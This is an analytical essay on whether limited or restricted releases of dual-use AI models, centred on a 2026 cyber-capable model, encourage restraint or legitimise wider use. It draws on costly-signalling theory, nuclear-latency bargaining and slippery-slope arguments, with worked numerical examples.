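# Limited demonstrations of dual-use AI capabilities: do they support restraint or legitimise the capability?

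## What counts as a limited demonstration, and how could one tell which effect it had?

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had turned out to be much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the recipients were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally, but that it hoped eventually to let its users deploy models of that class at scale.

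Supporters of limited demonstrations think that they prove the danger is real, give defenders more time and make a developer's promise to hold back believable. Critics think that they create customers, a precedent and imitators, which lead to general use. Scientists, soldiers and police forces have had similar disputes over nuclear weapons, experiments on dangerous viruses, attempts to cool the climate and surveillance tools. Much of the argument is about terms that the two sides use differently, and about what later evidence could show which effect a demonstration had.

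### Dual-use capabilities and the four kinds of demonstration

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Finding software vulnerabilities is the usual example, since the same discovery lets an owner repair a program and lets an intruder break into it. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term to whole models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, repeats the order's examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and evading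 human control through deception. Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that AI is dual-use on two levels, because people can misuse a system as it stands and can also rework a system whose makers meant it only for good. Easy modification therefore matters, since a developer that releases a harmless system may be giving others most of what they need to build a dangerous one.

A limited demonstration is any deliberately small showing of a dual-use AI capability. Anthropic's programme was a restricted release, in which the developer gives a working model only to users it has approved.

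A published proof of concept shows that something can be done but does not offer a service that does it. Microsoft researchers found, in computer simulation, that toxins redesigned with AI might in most cases get past the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, they spent ten months developing a patch that went out to those companies around the world. They published the work in *Science* in October 2025. By then the project had run confidentially for about two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

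In a private showing, a developer demonstrates the capability to officials. On 21 April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser restrictions on security work, to about 50 cyber-defence practitioners from across the federal government (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). The remaining kind of limited demonstration is the first stage of a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them to observe effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019.

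These kinds of demonstration can overlap. Officials who wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber after the Washington event could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, under the same vetting as commercial customers, so the private showing was also a way to recruit users for a restricted release. A restricted release may also turn out to be the first stage of a staged one. Anthropic said its own model would stay restricted, but similar models would reach more users once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, though it gave no date.

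A deferral, by contrast, is a decision to postpone building, testing or releasing something when one could go ahead now. The April announcement combined the two, since Anthropic deferred general release and demonstrated the model to a few dozen organisations. But a developer can defer without demonstrating anything. Solaiman's most closed category includes systems that only a select group inside the company knows about, and a deferral of that sort persuades nobody, equips nobody and sets no example. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of the release decision, argues for going further than deferral. In its game, defenders have to build and test a patch while attackers need only turn a flaw into a weapon, so giving both sides the AI model on the same day favours the attackers. The paper concludes that, for a dual-use model otherwise fit to deploy, controlling the order in which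 groups get access protects more than withholding the model from everyone. Critics of limited demonstrations can agree with all of this and still object that the early steps change what people will accept later.

### Between closed and open

Solaiman places releases of generative AI on a gradient with six levels: fully closed; staged; hosted on the developer's servers behind a simple interface; available through a programming interface (an API), which allows more research and integration; downloadable; and fully open, with training data and documentation included. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over misuse. Developers can also gate hosted, API or downloadable access by choosing who gets it. Restricted releases fall in this gated middle, and they sometimes become more open than the developer intended. In 2022 Stability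 AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Shevlane calls holding a middle position "structured access". The user interacts with the system at arm's length, under two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and which of its capabilities are available. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to bypass the use controls. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens only some rooms in a building. Structured access works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, block abusers and withdraw a capability that proves harmful.

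Know-how cannot be controlled this way. The person who shares it cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. Shevlane also argues that, for dual-use technologies, no intermediate amount of know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Anthropic can close an account on a hosted restricted release, but nobody can recall a proof of concept once it is published in *Science*, so Microsoft's ten months of quiet patching make sense. A company that can close accounts may still decide not to for commercial reasons if paying customers have come to depend on them.

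### Whose restraint?

Restraint means forgoing or limiting use of a capability, and a claim that a demonstration "supports restraint" means little unless it says whose restraint. The Glasswing announcement concerned Anthropic, its rivals and governments. Anthropic limited its own release. It warned rivals that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely, and invited other AI companies to help set industry standards. It wanted governments to help assess and reduce the risks, and to help keep a "decisive lead" in AI for the United States and its allies. Restraint by one party doesn't guarantee restraint by another. A developer may hold back for a year while its competitors sell freely, or competitors may hold back for a while out of caution without any rule requiring them to continue.

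Binding rules also need somebody to write and apply them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes three ways to decide who gets access to what. Developers can classify their own systems, as they do today, which is quick but lacks an independent check. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. The paper recommends a third option, in which an independent body certifies each classification against published evaluations. Anthropic decided for itself when it chose its partners in April. It suggested that an independent body might one day take over large cybersecurity projects of this sort, but that falls well short of giving up the decision about who receives the model.

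The opposite effect, legitimisation, occurs when the demonstration itself, rather than evidence of safety, makes wide use of a capability more acceptable. If a year of vetted use shows that the safeguards hold, and the developer opens access for that reason, the pilot has served as a test. If access widens because customers have got used to the tool or a competitor has started selling one, while nobody has learned anything new about the danger, the demonstration has legitimised the capability. Real cases will usually involve both, and developers have a strong incentive to describe legitimisation as testing.

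### What one can observe

Nobody can measure acceptability or resolve directly, but both leave traces in what happens later.

| Outcome | Would suggest restraint | Would suggest legitimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access later | The group stays small, or grows after published findings on safety | The group grows with demand, without new findings |
| At what price | Price and terms keep use to the stated purpose | The capability sells like any other product |
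| With which safeguards | Safeguards get stronger as access widens | Safeguards stay as they were, or loosen, as access widens |
| What rivals do | They hold back or accept similar limits | They launch equivalents and cite the precedent |
| What happens to rules | New rules bind developers who would rather release | Rules write the existing practice into law and leave it there |

Price, access and rules are all imperfect evidence of a demonstration's effect. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once its free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens; a successor later in 2026 was priced at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A fall like that lets more organisations afford sustained use, but AI prices tend to fall whether or not a developer has run a pilot, so price alone is weak evidence. Anthropic describes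 Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, for wider release, as the same underlying model, with safeguards on Fable that block or limit its performance in risky areas. How far the capability has spread therefore depends on how well those safeguards work, which one cannot tell from a list of customers for the restricted product. Rules may be the most ambiguous evidence, since a law requiring vetted access would restrain a careless developer but also give the vetted trade a permanent licence.

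Secrecy makes it harder to tell which effect a demonstration had. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed circle of users with OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which grew to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and warns that the public cannot measure the results if access is completely closed. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the model reduced the total amount of security work or shifted it to the people who maintain the software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a partial remedy by recommending that developers write a memorandum for each release decision. The memorandum would state the period the decision covers, the groups it affects, each group's estimated chance of getting the capability with and without the restriction, and what would cause the decision to be reconsidered.

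### What would have happened anyway

The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a developer lends a model to 50 organisations, and two years later anybody can buy the same capability. That sequence does not show that the pilot caused the sale. Rivals might have reached the same point on their own, and the developer might have sold the model to everyone on the first day if it had not chosen a pilot.

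Mythos Preview illustrates the difficulty, because capability was already rising fast before Anthropic announced the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete reliably. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed well above both trends. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within weeks GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts,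 compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

A few weeks is very little time to develop a model like GPT-5.5 in response to the April demonstration, so the demonstration is a poor explanation of what the model could do. It might still explain how OpenAI released its cyber models. GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared with tiered access about a week after Mythos Preview, which looks like imitation. But the Trusted Access programme predated GPT-5.4-Cyber, so some of the arrangement was already in place.

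How close the two companies were depends on the test. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while AISI found that GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on a US government test of writing working exploits. The wider the true gap, the longer Anthropic's decision kept the capability scarce, and the more effect the demonstration could have had.

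Mosk also shows how to build the missing comparison for the narrower question of whether access to the model led firms to disclose more flaws in their software. Anthropic had picked large American firms whose products much of the economy relies on, so comparing those firms before and after access would not have separated the model's effect from other changes at the firms. Mosk instead compared them with technology firms from China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms had excluded before the programme existed. Relative to that group, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures. Mosk acknowledges limits to this comparison. Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules and had other AI tools, so the result measures Mythos Preview against those tools rather than against no AI. A check against other non-Chinese firms has to stop in May 2026, because Anthropic admitted about 150 more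 organisations in June.

That method works because some firms had no access. The demonstration's effect on norms has no such comparison group, since rival developers and legislators everywhere could read the announcement. The remaining evidence is weaker. It consists of plans that were in place beforehand, the reasons people gave at the time, and cases in which a similar capability spread without a demonstration. NIST limits its misuse guidance to marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what malicious actors could already do. The effect of a demonstration is likewise only what it adds to what would have happened without it.

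### One demonstration, several audiences

Even when a demonstration's effect is measured well, it may differ between viewers, because they want different things from the same capability. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing on their cyber models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, while both companies were working to get federal agencies access to the models. Committee members attended a separate briefing on models whose safeguards had been bypassed, and saw how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. They said afterwards that it made regulation feel more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A legislator who watches such a session may come away wanting guardrails, while a security official at OpenAI's event may want access to the model.

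A single government can be split in this way. The National Security Agency was testing Mythos Preview in the same month that the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Axios, urged Anthropic not to broaden access. A single institution can be split too. Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model's risks, as Mosk notes, when JPMorganChase was already a launch partner. A rival bank that took the warning seriously had equally good reason to want the capability kept from criminals and to ask Anthropic for access to it.

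## How could a limited demonstration strengthen restraint?

Supporters of limited demonstrations hope they will encourage restraint by governments, rivals and the developer itself. A working capability can prove to all three that a danger exists. Forgoing revenue to withhold the capability can show that the developer means what it says. The developer can also ask for something in return for withholding it.

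### Proving the danger

A developer that announces a dangerous model may be right, mistaken or looking for attention, and outsiders can't easily tell which from the announcement alone. Demonstrating the model gives them results to check. If it finds a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can try to reproduce the flaw. Such results are harder to fake than an announcement, because a company without such a model would struggle to find the flaws.

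For a demonstration to lead to restraint, somebody outside the company has to check the results, and people who did not check them have to trust those who did. Somebody with power over the capability then has to decide that limiting it is the right response. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic issued a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for Mythos Preview. Most readers could not run the model themselves, but AISI could, so its test results are better evidence than the developer's own account.

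The decision to limit the capability is the least certain step. Proof that a model can break into networks does not show that withholding the model is the best policy, and a government that accepts the proof may want the model for itself. Proof also draws attention to the developer, which has the dangerous capability and can sell it at any time.

### Why a promise has to cost something

A developer's promise to hold back is weak evidence on its own, since one that planned to sell would promise the same. Economists and political scientists usually address this problem with the idea of a costly signal, an action that reveals intentions because an insincere actor would not find it worthwhile.

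The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using the job market as an example. Employers cannot see directly how able an applicant is. If able people find a degree easier to get than others do, employers can use it to identify them, even if they learned nothing useful on the course. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that how hard such a signal is to send has to vary with the hidden quality. If everybody found a degree equally easy to get, employers could not use it to judge ability.

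*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to states. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Leaders can also tie their own hands by making a commitment before a domestic audience that will punish a retreat. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

Quek noticed that these mechanisms differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, two of them new. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender bears in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. The sender bears reducible costs immediately but can recover them by keeping its word.

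Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table lists their examples alongside the forms each mechanism might take in a restricted release.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI policy | Possible form in a restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | A published promise to keep access closed until named safeguards work |
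| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Free use of the model for defenders |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Sales forgone in each month of restriction |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a chance to recover the money | Investment in more interpretable models | Research on safeguards that later permit a safe, wider sale |

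Forgone sales are probably the largest of these costs, so this report treats Anthropic's delay of its chatbot Claude in 2022 as an installment cost. They are also the easiest to stop paying, since a developer that opens access next month gives up no sales after that, and observers know it. Quek points out that when a sender may stop paying its installments, it may also need to tie its hands. A published commitment can do this if breaking it would hurt the developer. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A promise of that kind does little to tie a company's hands if the company can rewrite it without losing much.

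Quek also tested the mechanisms in controlled experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, whereas reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments were about international relations, so they are only suggestive about software companies. If the pattern carries over, a delay of a week or two would persuade hardly anyone, while a modest investment in safeguards might persuade some people.

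Who sees the signal also matters. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that policymakers have to choose whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels. A private demonstration to officials may prove that a capability exists, but the public cannot hold the developer to a promise it never heard. A developer's other conduct can also obscure a signal. The full report gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023 with a detailed system card. Researchers received the card well, but it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier and competitors had begun to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews to catch up.

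### A worked example

Suppose a developer would earn 100, in arbitrary units, from releasing a model generally and 30 from restricting its release. Restricting release then means forgoing 70. A reputation for care is worth 40 to any developer, since it may attract customers and staff. Only a sincere developer also assigns a value, 50, to avoiding the harm that general release would cause.

| Choice | Sincere developer | Insincere developer |
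|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 100 |
| Restricted release that earns 30 | 30 + 40 + 50 = 120 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Restricted release that earns 70 | 70 + 40 + 50 = 160 | 70 + 40 = 110 |

When restricted access earns 30, the sincere developer withholds because it gives up 70 but gains 90 in reputation and avoided harm. The insincere developer would give up the same 70 but gain only 40, so it releases. Anyone who sees a developer withhold can therefore conclude that it is sincere.

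Now suppose banks and software companies will pay enough for early access that the restricted release earns 70. Withholding then costs only 30, which is less than the reputation alone is worth. Both developers withhold, so the observer learns nothing about either.

With the other numbers unchanged, withholding identifies a sincere developer only if it costs between 40 and 90, so restricted access has to earn between 10 and 60. If it earns less than 10, even the sincere developer chooses full release. To be believable, a restricted release therefore has to earn much less than a full release would, but still enough for a sincere developer to choose it.

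The second case assumes that a developer still gains the full 40 in reputation when withholding proves nothing. Sceptical observers would give it less. Suppose they start out 50 per cent confident that a developer is sincere, and give credit in proportion to their confidence. If every developer withheld, the reputation would be worth only 20, less than the 30 a developer loses by withholding, and some insincere developers would go back to releasing. The situation is stable when a third of the insincere developers withhold. Three in four of those who withhold are then sincere, and the reputation is worth 30, so an insincere developer does equally well by withholding or releasing. Seeing a developer withhold then raises the sceptics' confidence from 50 per cent to 75, well short of the certainty in the first case.

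The example also assumes that the developer has a choice. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. Sincere and insincere developers may both comply with such a request, so a limited release made on request is much weaker evidence of the developer's intentions than a voluntary one.

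### Is "too dangerous to release" advertising?

Critics often reply to announcements like Anthropic's that "too dangerous to release" is a sales pitch, because it tells customers how powerful the product is. In terms of the example, they are claiming that restricted access and the publicity together earned at least as much as general release would have, in which case an insincere developer would also have withheld the product.

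The premise that developers value a reputation for care is plausible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was on OpenAI's board when it was published. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she later said Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to push her off the board because of the report, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But if her account is right, an unfavourable comparison in a think-tank report mattered a good deal to OpenAI.

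To judge whether the reputation was worth more money than the forgone sales, one would need to know what the restricted users paid and how much the publicity raised the developer's other sales. One would also need to know what the model would have earned on general sale over the same period, minus the sales it would have taken from the developer's older models. Computing capacity matters too, because a company that could not have served every customer gave up less by turning some away.

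Some evidence suggests that withholding a model is expensive. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup a significant share of a model's training cost in the few months when it is broadly on sale and still ahead of its competitors. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was objecting to government limits on access, so he had reason to stress the cost, but his reasoning would apply equally to a delay chosen by the developer.

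An opinion piece, *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model*, suggests the opposite. It imagines Microsoft, Google and Amazon paying for a 90-day security preview to keep their main products from being broken into on the day the model goes public, and argues that they would be willing to pay enormous sums. If so, restricted access might earn something like the 70 in the second case. The piece speculates about what Anthropic could charge, though, and doesn't report what the company earned.

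Anthropic's total revenue doesn't show how much the company lost by restricting Mythos Preview or gained from the publicity. *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing*, a newsletter article, puts Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $10.6 billion, more than double the first quarter's. Mythos Preview appeared in that quarter, but the total includes every other product.

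Sales of Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic later put on general release, give a rough idea of the forgone sales. *Same Mine, Opposite Blueprints*, from another newsletter, Signal / Noise, cites figures from Ramp, which tracks spending at 70,000 businesses. More than two months after its launch, Fable 5 made up about 11 per cent of what those businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. The same share of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would be about $1.2 billion, some of which would have replaced purchases of its older models. The estimate is crude, because Ramp's businesses are not the whole market and Fable 5 had its own price and safeguards, but it suggests that withholding a model of this kind could cost a lot of money without threatening the company. Without figures for the income from restricted users and the value of the publicity, nobody can say which case of the example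 Anthropic was in.

Even if restricting access is profitable, as the objection claims, it can still protect the public. If both developers in the example restrict access equally well, the public is as safe from the insincere developer's model as from the sincere one's. The danger may also be real, since outside tests of a model's capabilities don't depend on why its developer withheld it. The developer's motive matters for predicting what happens next. An insincere developer will open access as soon as restriction stops being profitable, and an observer who can't tell the two developers apart doesn't know whether to expect that.

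### Bargaining from capability

Besides being believed, a developer may want rivals to accept the same limits, or governments to impose them on everyone, and it could offer its own restraint in exchange. States have long bargained in a similar way with nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) gives several examples. Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted while it sought the return of Okinawa from the United States. In the early 1990s North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the Americans provided energy assistance.

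In this kind of bargaining, the other side has to believe both the threat that the state might build a bomb if refused and the promise that it will stop if it gets what it wants. The threat is weak if the state has too little capability, but a state that has nearly finished a bomb has to go to great lengths to show that it will stop there. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, adds that nuclear programmes become harder to redirect as they mature.

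Volpe concludes that a state's bargaining position is best in a "Goldilocks zone", which it enters when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. He found that the zone came at about the same technical stage in South Korea, Japan and North Korea, though the countries were very different. In his later book, *Leveraging Latency*, he rejects the common view that a state gains leverage by getting closer to the bomb.

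By analogy, a developer that only warns about a future capability has nothing to trade, while one that has built a large business on it will struggle to persuade anyone that it would give that business up. A limited demonstration might fall between the two, because the developer shows that it has the capability before most customers have started using it.

The comparison fits the promise better than the threat. When Anthropic warned that such models would spread, it was predicting what rivals would do, not threatening to release its own. *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model* likewise states that nobody in its imagined preview is saying "pay us or we will release". A developer that did say so would gain leverage but damage its reputation, and a good reputation is part of what makes withholding worthwhile.

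AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of fissile material. A state has to build and run plants to produce it before it can make a bomb, and inspectors can look for those plants. A developer with a finished model on its own servers can approve more customers with little further construction. Inspection is harder too. An article in War on the Rocks draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe about how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. According to the article, a large cluster of AI chips is a visible industrial site, which helps with monitoring, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rival asked to match a developer's restraint would have trouble checking that the developer was keeping to it.

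Greater capability can also make a sincere promise too expensive to keep. Suppose the better model in the example would earn 150 from general release, up from 100, while restricted access would still earn 30. Withholding it now costs 120 in lost earnings, more than the 90 that withholding is worth to the sincere developer, so that developer releases too. The result could differ if the better model were also more dangerous, because the developer would place a higher value on avoiding harm. But the developer may still give more weight to monthly sales income than to a harm that may never happen.

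Toner took a similar view of the companies themselves in 2024, when she and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Hetzner reports. But when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, she called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios added that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time, and that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

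## How could a limited demonstration legitimise the capability?

Critics can accept that a limited demonstration is harmless in itself and still oppose it because they expect it to make later, harmful steps more likely. This is a slippery slope argument. Logic textbooks often list such arguments as fallacies, and politicians often use them to predict disaster without explaining how one step would lead to the next. To support their prediction, critics have to identify a mechanism, the conditions under which it works and some sign that would show it working.

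### What the argument has to show

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision A, which one might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about a decision B, which one opposes. A need not logically imply B, and the two may be easy to tell apart. Lending a model to 50 vetted firms is clearly different from selling it to the public, but the first could still make the second more likely if the people who decide later, such as new management, another government or a rival company, do not draw the line there.

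B doesn't have to be inevitable either, a point Rizzo and Whitman also make in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. A may even make B less likely. Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, but he points out that registration might instead energise gun-rights groups, or work so badly that voters lose faith in gun control. Most of his illustrations are hypothetical because he found it hard to show that A had caused B in historical cases.

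Philosophers have had a similar dispute over research on stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, argues that the case for abandoning such research needs two premises: that research will lead to deployment, and that there are decisive moral reasons not to deploy. He doubts both, and against the first he notes that only about one drug compound in nine gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme.

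Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, replies that this sets the standard too high. Sensible critics worry that, once a programme has momentum, the process that decides on deployment will stop responding to moral objections. They don't claim that research makes deployment certain. If that threat is credible and the result could be catastrophic, Andow argues, a precautionary principle would justify safeguards before anybody has proved that the slope exists. He does not claim that the threat is credible, and he leaves the defence of the principle to others. But he thinks that when the UN's climate panel reported "low agreement" in 2022 on whether research would create a slippery slope, it should instead have assessed whether there was a credible threat of one.

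Andow's version suits AI better because an observer can check whether bad news about a capability could still stop its wider release. Callies's drug example partly supports him. A regulator can refuse a compound that a company wants to sell, whereas Anthropic itself decided who would receive Mythos Preview. But precaution gives less guidance about AI than Andow's argument might suggest, because withholding a model from defenders is also dangerous if attackers are about to get an equivalent.

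### Lower costs for the next step

A first step can lead to a second without changing anybody's opinion. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20 per cent of voters oppose them altogether, 20 per cent want them only if the police soon erase the tapes and do not use face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. Of the voters who like cameras in some form, three in ten still think that installing them costs too much.

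A proposal for the full system would therefore fail with 42 per cent of the vote, while the limited system passes with 56 per cent. Once the cameras are up, the objection about cost disappears and the full system passes with 60 per cent, so the voters who wanted only limited cameras have helped to bring about the system they opposed.

The same thing can happen when one developer makes both decisions. Suppose a general release of a capability is worth 80 to the developer, in arbitrary units, and costs 100, so the developer decides against it. The developer then runs a pilot that covers 40 of the fixed cost, perhaps by building monitoring software that a general release would also need. The remaining cost is 60, which is less than 80, so the developer releases the capability, although nobody has learned anything about safety. If the pilot also reveals a harm of 30, however, the value falls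 to 50, which is less than the remaining cost, and the developer does not release it.

| Situation | Value to the developer | Cost still to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 80 | 100 | No deployment |
| Pilot reveals nothing | 80 | 60 | Deployment |
| Pilot reveals harm of 30 | 50 | 60 | No deployment |
| Pilot reveals harm of 30, half of which falls on others | 65 | 60 | Deployment |

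Before the pilot, the developer would not deploy anything worth less than 100. Afterwards it will deploy anything worth more than 60, so evidence of harm has to reduce the value by more than 20 to prevent deployment. The last row is the most troubling for AI, because much of the damage from a misused hacking tool would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that ignores this damage will deploy even after a result that should have stopped it.

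The example also shows when this mechanism is unlikely. A developer that foresaw the whole sequence and paid for all of it would not run the pilot just to prepare for deployment, because it would spend 40 to gain 20. The pilot has to be worth something in itself, or someone else, such as a government or the pilot's users, has to pay for part of it. What the money buys must also be useful in the next step. Volokh notes that a government could deliberately buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. Monitoring software built for a restricted release would still be useful in a general release, while a team that checks applicants' identities would be less so. One sign of the mechanism would be a wider release that comes soon after costs fall, with no new findings about safety.

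Limits also cost money to maintain. Volokh argues in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that an intermediate rule may give way because it is burdensome to apply. His example is the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of eliminating the obscenity exception, partly because the obscenity test seemed so hard to administer. A developer with thousands of applications to check may be tempted to simplify its rules. It could do so by refusing all newcomers, but admitting nearly everyone would bring in more money.

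### People with a stake in continuing

A pilot creates jobs, habits and contracts. Andow reproduces Callies's list, compiled from earlier writers, of ways geoengineering research might gather momentum. Scientists generally want their projects to continue, and people like to justify money they have already spent. Starting a programme tends to create institutions whose mission is to promote it, and even basic, safe research can produce a lobby for deployment. In *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes a political version, in which a first decision changes who has influence over the next. For example, if a country lets immigrants vote before they become citizens, they may vote for more immigration.

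A restricted release can work this way only if its users would lose something noticeable when it ended, and if the developer or the government would listen to them. A firm that had tried the model for a month would hardly miss it, but a bank that had reorganised its security department around the model would complain, and the developer's sales staff would probably side with the bank.

But pilot users may oppose opening the programme to others as well as ending it. Early access gives them an advantage over other firms, and they may prefer to keep it. They also have reason to fear criminals who would gain access under a general release. The developer's staff and the firms without access have more to gain from expansion.

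McKinnon's *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* suggests a way to recognise this mechanism. McKinnon considers a society locked in to a technology when it keeps the technology because abandoning it would be expensive, rather than for the technology's merits. An established programme also makes it harder for a better alternative to start, since the alternative has to pay its own start-up costs and lacks the programme's experience. If a pilot's defenders first justify it by the flaws it has helped to fix, and later mainly by the disruption that closing it would cause, they have probably become dependent on it.

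### Precedent

Once a developer has given some outsiders access, the next applicant can ask for equal treatment. People then debate the terms of access instead of whether to allow it, and anyone who still wants to debate whether to allow it has to reopen a matter that others consider settled.

Volokh attributes part of this shift to what he calls the is-ought heuristic. Most people lack the time to study every policy, so they treat a law's existence as some evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them. Courts can reason similarly. Although no federal statute required it to, the US Supreme Court allowed wrongful-death claims in maritime law in 1970 because legislatures had accepted such claims in so many other settings.

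Volokh expects the effect to be stronger where many people have no firm opinion, where they weigh each case instead of following an ideology, where they trust the institution that decided, and where the subject seems to call for experts. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven. Access to hacking models is a technical subject, and few voters can have firm opinions about it. It is less clear that people would trust the institution that decided. A company's decision about its own product has less authority than a law, and people who suspect that the company just wants sales will not infer much from it. They might infer more from a government's decision to use the model.

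The effect of a restricted release also depends on why people remember it as acceptable. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh observes that a law influences later decisions through what people perceive as its justification. If people remember the release as acceptable because defenders need good tools, the precedent favours any later customer who claims to be a defender. But if they remember that it was acceptable because the group was small and the developer could close accounts, the precedent favours keeping those limits, and a rival that sold a similar model openly would have to justify doing so. The arguments for the next release can show which precedent people have accepted. If supporters cite the pilot and discuss only price, eligibility and liability, they already assume that releasing the capability is permissible.

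### Familiarity

Familiarity can legitimise a capability among people who have stopped thinking about it, whereas people who rely on a precedent are still reasoning about the new case. In McKinnon's example from climate engineering, people tend to prefer whatever arrangement already exists. Children born during a long deployment would grow up with different expectations from their parents', and perhaps only older people would miss blue skies.

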